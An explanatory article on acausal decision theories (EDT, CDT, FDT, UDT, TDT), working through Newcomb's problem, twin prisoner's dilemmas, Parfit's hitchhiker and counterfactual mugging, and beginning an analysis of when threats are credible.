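# Acausal decision theories and the threats they seem to make binding

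## Choosing when someone has predicted your choice

An acausal threat is a threat that the target learns of only by reasoning about what the threatener would do, without receiving any message. The two need never meet or even live at the same time. The idea belongs to decision theory, the part of philosophy and mathematics that studies how an agent with given beliefs and goals should choose. Three theories in this field, called updateless, timeless and functional decision theory, appeared between 2009 and 2017. Under these theories, an agent should choose as if its choice also determined what accurate predictors have already concluded about it. Agents who choose this way can cooperate without contact, and it seems that one could also threaten another. In 2010 a writer using the name Roko argued that a future superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, could give people living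 now a reason to help build it.

All three theories grew out of an older quarrel about a puzzle with two boxes. Following the quarrel takes only a little arithmetic.

### Expected utility

A utility is a number for how much an agent wants an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* works through the case of a student who wonders whether to study for an exam. Passing without having had any fun is worth 1 to her, and failing without fun is worth −8. Passing after having fun is worth 5, and failing after having fun −2. She puts her chance of passing at 90% if she studies and 20% if she doesn't. So:

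- Studying: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1
- Not studying: 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6

She should study.

One act "dominates" another when it does better in every possible state of the world, but dominance is a safe guide only where those states don't depend on the act. Not studying seems to dominate studying, because whether she will pass or fail, she would rather have had the fun. This argument is mistaken because studying raises the probability of passing, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains with much the same example.

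Decision theorists disagree about what "depend" means in that sentence. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the act that would be the best news to learn one had chosen. Under EDT, a state depends on an act whenever learning of the act would change the state's probability. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. Under CDT, a state depends on an act only if the act causally influences it. The student gets the same advice from both, since studying is good news about the exam only because it helps her pass. The advice differs when an act is a sign of something it does not help cause.

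### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented such a case in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) describe a version in which the predictor's past guesses were right 99% of the time. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000, and box B is opaque. She may take both boxes or only box B. The predictor has already guessed what she will do, and has left. Box B holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected her to take only that box, and is empty otherwise. The agent knows all this, and for simplicity a dollar counts as one unit of utility.

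| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

An EDT agent considers how likely box B is to be full given each act. The chance is 99% given that she takes only box B and 1% given that she takes both.

- Only box B: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

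She takes one box. (In their calculation for the EDT agent Yudkowsky and Soares print the first figure as $999,000. This is a slip, and the correct $990,000 appears a little later, where an agent following their own theory does the same sum.)

A CDT agent instead assigns the same probability, p, to box B being full whichever act she considers, because nothing she does now can change what is in it. Taking only box B is then worth $1,000,000 × p. Taking both is worth $1,001,000 × p + $1,000 × (1 − p), which simplifies to $1,000,000 × p + $1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever p is, so she takes both. Because the predictor can follow this reasoning too, box B is almost certainly empty.

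Martin Gardner put the puzzle to the readers of *Scientific American* in July 1973, and Nozick agreed to go through the letters. Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974) gives Nozick's count of the first 148: 89 readers would take one box and 37 would take both, while most of the rest thought the conditions impossible or proposed to cheat. Many of the one-boxers had noticed that the predictor need only be slightly better than chance. If the predictor is right with probability q, EDT values one box at $1,000,000 × q and both at $1,001,000 − $1,000,000 × q, so one box is better when q is above 0.5005.

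One-boxers point out that nearly everyone who took one box left with $1 million, nearly everyone who took both left with $1,000, and the agent wants only money. Two-boxers agree. Nozick remarked in the column that they expect to go home with $1,000 and aren't trying to outwit the predictor, but still think that taking both boxes is right.

To support taking both boxes, *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a friend who has seen inside box B and can signal which choice would leave the agent better off. The friend will signal "both" whether the box is empty or full, so EDT tells the agent to do the opposite of what she knows a fully informed well-wisher would advise. One-boxers do end up richer, but people who fly business class are also richer than people who fly economy, and nobody gets rich by buying the more expensive ticket. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, the philosopher David Lewis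 described the two-boxer's view that the agent has no choice about whether to take the million, only about whether to take another thousand.

Nozick also argued from a case without a predictor. A man knows that his father was one of two men, only one of whom carried a gene that kills in middle life and also gives its bearers a taste for scholarship. The man somewhat prefers an academic career to professional baseball. Nozick called it "perfectly wild" for him to choose baseball on the ground that choosing scholarship would be a sign of the gene, since his choice doesn't affect who his father was. A one-boxer therefore has to explain why a prediction differs from a gene, and the theories in the next section offer an answer. Two-boxers face a difficulty too. Spencer and Wells argue in *Why Take Both Boxes?* that the causal version of the dominance principle is false because it has counterexamples,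 though they defend taking both boxes on other grounds.

### The prisoner's dilemma against a twin

The same conflict arises between two ordinary decision-makers who are similar enough, so it matters even if the predictor seems like science fiction.

In a prisoner's dilemma two people in separate rooms must each cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, the other player is the agent's psychological twin. The two reason in the same way from the same considerations, and both know it. They cannot communicate. The agent's own payoffs are these:

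| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Defect | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

A CDT agent reasons that her act has no effect on her twin and that defecting brings an extra $1,000 in either case, so she defects. Her twin reasons the same way, and each leaves with $1,000. An EDT agent cooperates because her cooperation is strong evidence that her twin will too, and both leave with $1,000,000.

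*Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis 1979) argues that the prisoner's dilemma, which here has the same payoffs as Newcomb's problem, is a version of it. In Lewis's setup, a player defects by taking a visible thousand dollars. She may also receive a million, but nothing she does now affects whether she will. The two problems differ only in the condition for the million. In Newcomb's problem, the agent receives it if someone predicted that she would leave the thousand, while in the prisoner's dilemma, a player receives it if the other player leaves hers. Lewis connects the two conditions by arguing that a very good way to predict the agent's choice would be to put a replica of her in a replica of her situation and watch what it does. The other prisoner is already such a replica, more or less faithful, in such a situation.

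The threshold of 0.5005 applies here too, so with these payoffs the two theories disagree even if the partner's choices match the agent's only slightly more often than chance. Other payoffs can require a closer match. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives an example in which two prisoners each serve one year if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other serves eight years. If there is an 80% chance that the partner will do the same as the agent, EDT calculates that she can expect 2.4 years if she stays silent and 4 if she confesses. EDT therefore favours silence, while CDT favours confession. Lewis would have defected even if he were certain that his partner would decide as he did.

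### Paying to be bound

A CDT agent who hears about Newcomb's problem early enough has reason to commit to taking only box B. Suppose someone offers to bind her to that choice before the predictor has begun to study her. Accepting would be a precommitment, which means binding oneself in advance to an act one might later prefer not to do. She decides on the offer before the prediction is made, so her decision can causally influence the prediction. If she accepts, the predictor will very probably fill the box, and she can expect $990,000. If she declines, she knows she will take both boxes, and she can expect $11,000. She should be willing to pay anything up to the difference, $979,000, to be bound.

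Once the predictor has left, she would refuse the same constraint, and if she had already accepted it, she would pay up to $1,000 to escape it.

Causal decision theorists know about this and mostly don't regard it as a refutation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they can grant that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box while holding that taking one box is irrational. Yudkowsky and Soares think it reflects poorly on a theory if it recommends that its followers stop following it in future dilemmas as soon as they can. They also ask why an agent who would have bound herself, given the chance, shouldn't act as though she had.

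People who have never heard of these theories find that last thought natural. When Wolfgang Schwarz taught Newcomb's problem to undergraduates, he found that few of the one-boxers reasoned as EDT does. The others were moved by the value of being committed to one box. After some discussion, many of the one-boxers agreed that their argument would also support leaving the $1,000 behind if both boxes were transparent and the million were visible. EDT recommends taking both boxes in that case, because the choice no longer gives any evidence about what is in them.

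### What "acausal" means

"Acausal" means without causal influence. The twins' choices are linked acausally because they match although neither twin affects the other. The word does not imply backward causation, in which a choice would change what was already in the box. Ordinary causation can explain why the prediction matches the choice, since the state of the agent's brain last night led both to the prediction and, by another route, to her choice this morning. Some of Gardner's correspondents did think that a real Newcomb's problem might force people to take backward causation seriously. Lewis observed that the prediction could even come at the same moment as the choice or afterwards, and the agent's problem would be the same so long as she could not affect the prediction.

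Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor's model of her to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both work properly and are adding 6288 and 1048, both will show 7336. Anyone who reads one display can be confident about what the other shows, though no signal has passed between them.

The two camps disagree about whether a link of this kind gives anyone a reason to act. Leslie (1991) imagined a double in the other half of the universe who throws a stone whenever Leslie does. He said that his throw "quasi-causes" the double's. He insisted that this was not true causation, but thought it just as good for getting things done, since he could have a bird killed over there just by throwing a stone in the right way here. Lewis had already described a similar link and denied that it should affect what one does.

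In an exercise in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the predictor is a demon who threatens to reveal what is in the opaque box unless the agent pays £100,000. A CDT agent pays nothing, because she will take both boxes whatever she sees. An EDT agent pays, because she expects to end up with less if she sees the contents. She would then take both boxes, which is worth £51,000 on average if the demon is right 95% of the time. If she pays and stays ignorant, she will take one box, which is worth £950,000 on average, or £850,000 after the payment.

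That demon still has to announce its terms. But if two agents' choices can be linked without contact, and if that link can give them a reason to cooperate, perhaps it can also let one threaten the other. A target might work out, without being told, that some distant or future agent would punish her for refusing it. The puzzle is whether this would give her any reason to comply.

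## How timeless, updateless and functional decision theory treat predictions

The acausal decision theories all give the same reason for treating a prediction differently from a gene, although the agent's choice causes neither. A good predictor has worked out what the agent's reasoning will conclude, while a gene contains no model of that reasoning.

The theories took shape on LessWrong, a web forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009. Yudkowsky had mentioned a "timeless decision theory" (TDT) there but had published no account of it. Wei Dai, another member, doubted that one would appear soon, and in August 2009 posted *Towards a New Decision Theory*, an alternative later named updateless decision theory (UDT). Within a week Yudkowsky replied with a summary of TDT, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, and in 2010 he set out the theory at length in *Timeless Decision Theory*. In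 2017 he and Nate Soares published functional decision theory (FDT), which restates the theories' shared idea in terms closer to those of academic philosophy.

### A lesion and a predictor

Yudkowsky and Soares use the smoking lesion problem to show how predictions differ from genes. The problem is set in an imaginary world where smoking does not cause cancer. Some people have an arterial lesion that makes them love smoking and, 99% of the time, gives them fatal lung cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. An agent who cannot tell whether she has the lesion values smoking at $1,000 and not dying of cancer at $1,000,000.

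An EDT agent treats smoking as evidence that she has the lesion. In the simplest case, everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does. Refraining is then worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and smoking is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, the same figures as in Newcomb's problem, so she refrains. A CDT agent reasons that smoking cannot give her the lesion. Whatever her chance of cancer, she is $1,000 better off if she smokes, so she smokes.

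An agent who follows EDT thus gives up the sure $1,000 in both problems, while one who follows CDT takes it in both. An agent who took one box and also smoked would do better overall than either, though the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued in 1978 that a rational agent must treat the two problems alike.

Yudkowsky argued that even a CDT agent has reason to treat Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion differently. His example replaces smoking with chewing gum. Gum-chewers often die of throat abscesses, but only because a gene makes people both fond of gum and prone to abscesses. Chewing gum actually protects against them. Among people with the gene, 89% of chewers die, compared with 99% of non-chewers. Among people without it, the figures are 8% and 11%. A CDT agent has reason to commit to taking one box before the predictor examines her, but no reason to commit to avoiding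 gum, because no commitment, however early, will change her genes.

FDT explains the asymmetry by subjunctive dependence. Two systems are subjunctively dependent when their behaviour agrees because both compute, or model, the same function. Two calculators that both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048 are an example. They don't need a shared history. The displays would still match if humans had built one calculator and aliens who discovered arithmetic independently had built the other.

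Correlation alone is not subjunctive dependence. Suppose a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink. If the owner in Paris had bought a green one, the one in Tokyo would still be pink. Ordinary causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. For example, someone who copies down what the Paris calculator shows would have written something else if it had shown something else.

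A predictor with a good model of the agent is like the second calculator. An imperfect model weakens the dependence without removing it, just as a calculator that occasionally fails is still good evidence of what another will show. The lesion is like the pink casing. So when an FDT agent imagines choosing differently, she also imagines a different prediction, but she doesn't imagine different arteries. She therefore takes one box in Newcomb's problem and smokes in the smoking lesion problem.

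Yudkowsky and Soares give little weight to the smoking lesion problem, which they call "badly confused" and advise philosophers to drop. The lesion works by creating a desire to smoke, so an agent who noticed that desire would already have evidence that she has the lesion, and smoking would give her no more. The puzzle arises only if she is unsure what she wants. Also, if everyone in her population followed EDT, nobody would smoke, and there would be no correlation between smoking and the lesion.

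In a clearer example, an agent may take $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, and she then needs a $1,000 check-up. Suppose an EDT agent believes that she nearly always takes the $1. Taking the $100 would then be a sign that a ray had hit her, for a net loss of $900, so she takes the $1 and her belief comes true. CDT and FDT agents take the $100.

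### The three formulas

Yudkowsky and Soares write EDT, CDT and FDT as three versions of the rule "choose the act a that maximizes the expected value of V", where V is the utility of the outcome.

- EDT: E(V | ACT = a, OBS = x)
- CDT: E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)
- FDT: E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

E is the expectation, an average weighted by the agent's probabilities, P. The upright bar means "given". ACT is what the agent does, OBS is what she observes, and x is the particular thing she has observed. The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and marks an intervention. It requires a graph, G, whose arrows run from each variable to the variables that depend on it. To carry out do(ACT = a), the agent sets ACT to a, follows the arrows forward, recalculates every variable they reach, and leaves everything else unchanged.

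In the EDT formula, which contains no intervention, the agent supposes she has learned that she will do a and updates all her beliefs accordingly, so every correlation counts. In the CDT formula, the arrows stand for causes. No arrow leads from her act to the contents of box B, so the probability that the box is full is the same whichever act she considers.

The graph for FDT also has variables for the outputs of mathematical functions. One of these, FDT(P, G, x), is the output of the agent's own decision procedure given her probabilities P, her graph G and her observations x. Arrows lead from it to her act and to the prediction. If she sets it to "one box", box B becomes 99% likely to be full, and if she sets it to "both boxes", box B becomes 1% likely to be full. Her expected payoffs are $990,000 and $11,000, as under EDT. In the smoking lesion problem, an arrow leads from the procedure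 to her act but not to the cancer, so she makes the same choice as under CDT.

Under TDT, an agent also chooses as though she were fixing the result of the computation she runs, as LessWrong's *Timeless decision theory* explains. Yudkowsky added such computations to Pearl's graphs and called the results timeless decision diagrams.

An FDT agent takes only one box, even though she is 99% sure that it is full and could take the extra $1,000 as well. She is that sure because she knows that she will take only one. To consider taking both, she has to suppose that her procedure reaches the other conclusion, and in that case the predictor would probably have left the box empty.

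The dominance argument for two-boxing holds the prediction fixed and varies the act. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336. They add that what counts as dominance depends on what each theory holds fixed, so an appeal to dominance cannot settle which theory is right.

### Leaving $1,000 beside a full box

An FDT agent uses her observation only to identify which output she is choosing, for instance the output for "I see a full box" or for "I see an empty box". She does not use it to rule out possibilities before comparing her options, so the FDT formula has no separate term OBS = x.

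This matters in a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from the computer scientist Gary Drescher. The predictor, again right 99% of the time, puts $1,000,000 in box B if and only if she predicts that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. Suppose the agent sees that box B is full.

CDT and EDT agents already know the prediction, so they compare $1,001,000 with $1,000,000 and take both boxes. An FDT agent compares two suppositions about what her procedure outputs when she sees box B full. Let q be the probability that she would take both boxes if she saw box B empty.

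- **Leave the $1,000.** With probability 0.99 the predictor foresees this and fills the box, and the agent gets $1,000,000. With probability 0.01 the predictor errs and leaves the box empty, and the agent gets $1,000 if she then takes both. The total is $990,000 + $10 × q.
- **Take both.** With probability 0.01 the predictor errs and fills the box, and the agent gets $1,001,000. With probability 0.99 the box is empty, and again she gets $1,000 if she takes both. The total is $10,010 + $990 × q.

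Someone who sees an empty box has no reason to leave the $1,000, so q is 1. The totals are then $990,010 for leaving the $1,000 when the other box is full and $11,000 for taking it, so the FDT agent leaves it even though she can see it.

The calculation is strange because the agent can see that the box is full, yet when she imagines taking both boxes, she imagines that it is probably empty. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that this is odd but reply that it works, because an agent who would take both boxes on seeing a full one will find an empty one 99 times out of 100. An EDT agent would even pay for a blindfold before the boxes came into view, just as she paid the demon to keep its secret, whereas an FDT agent never expects information to make her worse off. *On Functional Decision Theory* rejects FDT's conclusion, arguing that taking both boxes guarantees the agent $1,000 more than taking one,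 and is rational even though the people who do it mostly end up poorer.

Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that the argument from results applies only to some problems. A mind reader could pay a million dollars to everyone who follows EDT, and FDT agents would then lose. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore claim only that FDT matches or beats its rivals in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends on what the agent does in the problem at hand and not on which theory leads her to do it. They have no formal definition of fairness. Defining it is difficult partly because a game could punish anyone who makes the same choice as a copy of a particular FDT agent. That agent would always lose and a CDT agent might win, even though the rules refer only to actions.

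The exact wording of the prediction also matters. If the predictor predicted only whether the agent would take one box, she could adopt the rule of taking one box only when the million is missing, and every prediction about her would be false. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) recommend that such problems make the prediction depend on the agent's rule for responding to what she sees, as the version above does.

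### Parfit's hitchhiker

Many people who would take both transparent boxes would make the opposite choice in a story from the philosopher Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver cannot enforce the deal but detects lies with 99% accuracy. Being left behind would be as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000.

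Once in the city, a CDT agent gains nothing by paying. An EDT agent already knows she is safe, so she would see paying only as evidence that she is $1,000 poorer. Both can foresee this in the desert, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver almost always leaves them there. An FDT agent pays, so she usually gets the ride.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that this problem is precisely equivalent to the one with transparent boxes. The payoffs bear them out:

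| | Transparent boxes | Hitchhiker |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor helps, agent gives up $1,000 | $1,000,000 | −$1,000 |
| Predictor helps, agent keeps $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $0 |
| Predictor does not help | $1,000 | −$1,000,000 |

Every payoff for the boxes is $1,001,000 higher than its counterpart for the hitchhiker, and adding the same amount to every outcome cannot change which choice is best. If the driver is wrong 1% of the time in either direction, an agent who would pay loses $10,990 on average, and one who wouldn't loses $990,000. The difference of $979,010 is the same as with the boxes.

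Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that framing explains why people want to pay the driver but take both boxes. The story about the boxes draws attention to a pile of money, while the one about the driver draws attention to a death in the desert. Refusing to pay the driver also betrays someone who has just saved the agent's life. This is a real moral difference between the stories, but it would have to be part of the agent's utilities, which in this version include only money and survival.

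A CDT or EDT agent would have bound herself to pay if she could have done so before the driver judged her. Under FDT, she should act as though she had bound herself. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests people would find this advice less absurd if they thought of it as cooperating with their past selves rather than as a theory of which act is best.

### Choosing a policy before looking

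Dai reached much the same advice by different reasoning. *Towards a New Decision Theory* asks the reader to take the place of an AI's decision algorithm, S. S has received an input X, which contains all its memories and sensory data, and must choose an output Y. The world is a larger program that runs S. Every program that runs S, or a logically equivalent procedure, on X will receive the same output.

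The AI may not know which program describes its world, so it has preferences about how a list of programs should run. It estimates how the programs would run for each possible output and chooses the output with the highest expected utility. It never uses X to change the probabilities of the programs. The AI can ignore any program that never runs S on X and doesn't depend on the output in any other way.

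Dai later found a flaw in this first version, which LessWrong's UDT page illustrates with a coin toss. Someone tosses a coin, shows the agent the result, and lets her choose between $10 and $20. They also simulate what she would have chosen had the coin landed the other way, and give her nothing if the two choices differ. Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that her other self would choose $10. Choosing $10 is then worth 0.8 × $10 = $8, and choosing $20 is worth 0.2 × $20 = $4. She may therefore choose $10, and so may her other self.

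The repair is to choose a policy, a complete rule stating what the agent does after each thing she might observe. "Choose $20 however the coin lands" is worth $20, so she follows it. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the value of a policy f as:

- UDT: EU(f) = the sum, over every possible history E, of M(f, E) × U(E)

Here E is one complete history that the programs might follow, and U(E) is its utility. M(f, E) serves as the probability that the agent assigns to E, supposing that she follows f. She bases it on her prior, the beliefs she holds before any observation. The calculation doesn't depend on any input, so she needs to do it only once. When an input arrives, she looks up the output that the best policy assigns to it.

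The FDT formula above selects one output for one observation, so it resembles Dai's first version. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a form of FDT that selects whole policies, and that the two forms differ only in some problems involving several agents.

Counterfactual mugging illustrates most clearly what it means to choose from the prior. Vladimir Nesov introduced the problem in March 2009, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*. A trustworthy and highly reliable predictor, usually called Omega, tosses a fair coin. In Dai's version, if it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid on heads. The coin has landed heads, and Omega explains the setup and asks for the money.

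Before the toss, if Omega never errs, the policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 and the policy of refusing is worth nothing, so a UDT agent pays. She also pays if Omega is fallible, as long as her policy of paying raises the chance that Omega predicts payment by more than one percentage point. Paying costs her $50 on average, and each percentage point adds $50 to her expected winnings. An FDT agent also pays, because the FDT formula keeps the tails case in the sum.

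CDT and EDT agents refuse to pay. They have seen heads, and in the only world they still consider possible, paying loses $100. A TDT agent also refuses, because it chooses an act based on what it already knows. Like UDT, TDT treats a choice as settling the output of a computation, but this gives the agent no reason to pay once it has stopped considering the tails case.

The older theories, CDT and EDT, differ on when an agent would commit to paying. Suppose Omega predicts what the agent will do by scanning and simulating her. According to LessWrong, a CDT agent would commit to paying if offered the chance before the scan, because the commitment would cause the simulation to pay. After the scan she declines, even if she has not yet seen the coin. An EDT agent accepts at any time until she sees how the coin landed. Both can also end up paying on heads if they think they might be the simulation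 inside Omega, because paying might then be what earns the $10,000.

Paying in the mugging is harder to justify than the choices in the other cases. An agent who leaves the $1,000 beside a full box still gets a million, and the hitchhiker who pays is alive. An agent who pays Omega has lost $100, and the gain that justifies the payment would have come only if the coin had landed the other way. *Another attempt to explain UDT* tries to make paying seem natural with the advice "You're all your copies at once." Someone who cares only about what happens from now on will see little reason to accept this advice. Even for someone who accepts it, whether to pay depends on which prior she calculates from.

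### Supposing an output that the algorithm does not give

All these calculations depend on what would follow if the agent's decision procedure gave a certain output. If the procedure is deterministic and in fact outputs "one box", it does so as a matter of logic, and there is no possible world in which the same procedure, with the same input, outputs "both boxes". Asking what would have happened if it had is like asking what would be true if 6288 + 1048 were 3159. Researchers call such a supposition a logical counterfactual, and they have no accepted account of how to reason about one.

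Yudkowsky and Soares concede that FDT's main drawback compared with CDT is that nobody has worked out how to find the non-causal arrows its graphs need. Pearl showed how to find the causal arrows from observation and experiment, but there is no such method for the others, so FDT's formula takes the graph as given. They say that the formula rests on "shakier philosophical foundations" than CDT's, and they describe finding these dependencies as perhaps the theory's largest open problem.

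They also argue that an agent can't avoid the problem by asking what would happen if she used a different procedure. That question involves no contradiction, but the predictor has modelled the procedure she actually uses. To get the right answer, she would have to imagine the predictor acting as if her actual procedure behaved like the different one, which brings back the question she was trying to avoid.

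*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) examines two attempts to make UDT precise. One uses a graph with a node for the agent's algorithm. To draw it, the agent would have to recognise her own algorithm wherever it runs, even if it is disguised or written in another programming language. She would also have to draw the right arrows to an opponent who copies her 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise, and to people who have only a rough idea of how she thinks.

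The other attempt uses mathematical proofs. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, and for each outcome it tries each policy, searching for a proof that if the agent's algorithm outputs that policy, the outcome follows. It returns the first policy for which it finds a proof. No real computer could finish this search, but Soares and Fallenstein wanted a definition of the best policy and didn't need it to be practical.

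Proof search fails as a definition of the best policy in a simple case. Suppose that a program always outputs "Low", and that the policies High, Medium and Low are worth 3, 2 and 1. One can prove that the program never outputs "Medium". In ordinary logic a false statement implies everything, so one can also prove that if the program outputs "Medium", the outcome is 3. The search may then return Medium as the best policy, although it is worth only 2. This problem doesn't arise when the algorithm evaluates its own choices. If it found a proof that it would not choose some policy, it would choose that policy and make the proof wrong, so it can't find such a proof if arithmetic is consistent.

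Even where the proof search works as intended, Soares and Fallenstein found some of its results uncomfortable. In a game they credit to Slepnev, a human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The human has heard that UDT agents are excellent predictors, so she writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1, its best response, so it gets $1 and the human gets $9, even though the agent is the better predictor.

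Yudkowsky and Soares call the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though that supposition may well be contradictory. People also have a rough sense of what others would have predicted about them if they had been about to act differently. The comparison with mathematicians fits an agent who is still deciding better than one who already knows what her procedure outputs, since mathematicians don't usually keep asking what would follow if a theorem they have proved were false.

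FDT's defenders have a better reply to the charge that FDT agents are deluded about what they control. A deterministic CDT agent will also perform only one act, and she too decides by imagining herself performing others. If it makes no sense to imagine a different output from a fixed procedure, it is hard to see how it could make sense to imagine a different act from a fixed physical system. This reply puts the two theories on an equal footing on control, but it leaves open what an FDT agent should imagine. Soares and Fallenstein were more doubtful in an earlier paper, writing that questions about logical counterfactuals might not be meaningful.

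### The two parts of functional decision theory

MacDermott and colleagues distinguish the effects of FDT's treatment of observations from the effects of its logical counterfactuals. They use mechanised causal graphs, which give each ordinary variable a parent that determines how the variable behaves. For the agent's decision, this parent is her policy. In Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from her policy to the way the predictor makes predictions, and the path continues to the prediction and the money.

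In this framework, an FDT agent intervenes on her policy and doesn't condition on what she has observed. MacDermott and colleagues call this updatelessness and stress that both changes are necessary. If she chose a policy but still conditioned on seeing that the box was full, she would take both transparent boxes.

Updatelessness alone doesn't make an agent cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma against its twin. Suppose that two machines run copies of the same source code. Under the ordinary physical notion of causation, an intervention on one machine's policy changes only what that machine does, so the agent defects. Under what MacDermott and colleagues call the logical notion of causation, the intervention changes what the code does wherever it runs, so the twin's policy changes too and the agent cooperates. They define FDT as updatelessness combined with logical causation.

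They then combine each of the two ways of treating observations with each of three ways of evaluating a choice. An "updateful" theory conditions on observations.

| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
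| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

An updateless CDT agent leaves the $1,000 beside the full box because the predictor has studied her policy and she chooses that policy without conditioning on what she sees. The strangest advice in this section therefore doesn't depend on logical counterfactuals. They are needed when her policy has no physical effect on the other party's, as with the twin.

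Dai's UDT is harder to classify. According to Soares, as quoted on LessWrong, Dai does not endorse FDT's causal-style graphs and would rather condition on facts about what the algorithm outputs, in the manner of EDT. MacDermott and colleagues think that UDT and FDT are meant to use the same notion of dependence, but note that they are hard to compare because neither is formally defined.

Their account leaves the gap in FDT open. An EDT agent could learn what she needs to know by watching similar agents face the same problem. A CDT agent could learn it from an experiment that randomly assigned acts to such agents, provided the predictor could not foresee the assignments. MacDermott and colleagues write that nobody can yet say how an FDT agent would learn it, "even in principle". An updateless EDT agent needs only observation, and updateless EDT gives the same answers as FDT in all three problems.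 The only disagreements they know of are in cases like the smoking lesion, which philosophers suspect of being badly defined, and they conclude that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT.

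## What a threat is and why an updateless agent can make one credible

An updateless agent leaves $1,000 beside a full box and pays Omega after losing a coin toss, because those policies looked best beforehand. Once the target of a threat has refused, the threatener can only lose by carrying it out, but the same reasoning could lead an updateless agent to do the harm she threatened.

### Demand, harm and cost

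A threat has three parts: a demand, a harm the threatener will do to the target if she refuses, and a cost to the threatener of doing it. In the running example, a threatener demands $1,000. If the target refuses, he will do $10,000 of damage to her, at a cost to himself of $5,000. Following through means doing the damage after she refuses. A dollar again counts as one unit of utility.

| | Threatener | Target |
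|---|---|---|
| No threat | $0 | $0 |
| Target pays | $1,000 | −$1,000 |
| Target refuses, threatener follows through | −$5,000 | −$10,000 |
| Target refuses, threatener lets it go | $0 | $0 |

In a book on bargaining and deterrence first published in 1960, the economist Schelling (1980) defined a threat as a claim that one will do something one would plainly prefer not to do when the time comes. If the speaker would want to do it anyway, Schelling suggested calling the claim a warning. For example, a householder who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is giving a warning, but one who says he will shoot is making a threat.

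The threatened harm has to be worse for the target than meeting the demand, or the target has no reason to comply. It doesn't have to be worse than what the threatener would suffer by carrying out the threat. Schelling made this point against the game theorists Luce and Raiffa, who had summed up threats in the phrase "This will hurt you more than it hurts me". He imagined someone who threatens to blow his brains out over another person's new suit unless he gets the last slice of toast. If the other person knows that the threatener has left himself no choice but to follow through, the threatener gets the toast, just as he would if he had threatened to throw his scrambled eggs.

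Trade also involves a demand and a loss for refusing it, since a buyer who rejects the seller's terms goes without the goods. *Extortion and trade negotiations* distinguishes extortion from trade by comparing each outcome with a default, which is what happens if nobody makes a threat. In extortion, the target is worse off than the default if she gives in, and also if she resists and the threatener follows through. The running example meets both conditions. In a trade, a seller who walks away only leaves the buyer at the default.

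Without a default outcome for comparison, we can't tell extortion from trade by the payoffs. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that extortion has the same payoff structure as bargaining over gains from trade. Compared with the outcome in which the threatener follows through, a payment of $1,000 leaves him $6,000 better off and the target $9,000 better off, which looks like an excellent bargain for both. Two stranded people, one with water and one with food, also avoid the worst outcome by making an exchange. But they were already in danger, whereas the target was safe until the threatener came along.

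### Two baselines

Robert Nozick, the philosopher who published Newcomb's problem, also wrote the essay that shaped later work on coercion. He called the default, or baseline, the "normal or natural or expected course of events". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion explains that "expected" can mean what people predict or what they think ought to happen. Nozick's example is a slave owner who beats a slave regularly and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave does a task. The proposal is an offer compared with what the slave predicts, but a threat compared with how people ought to treat him.

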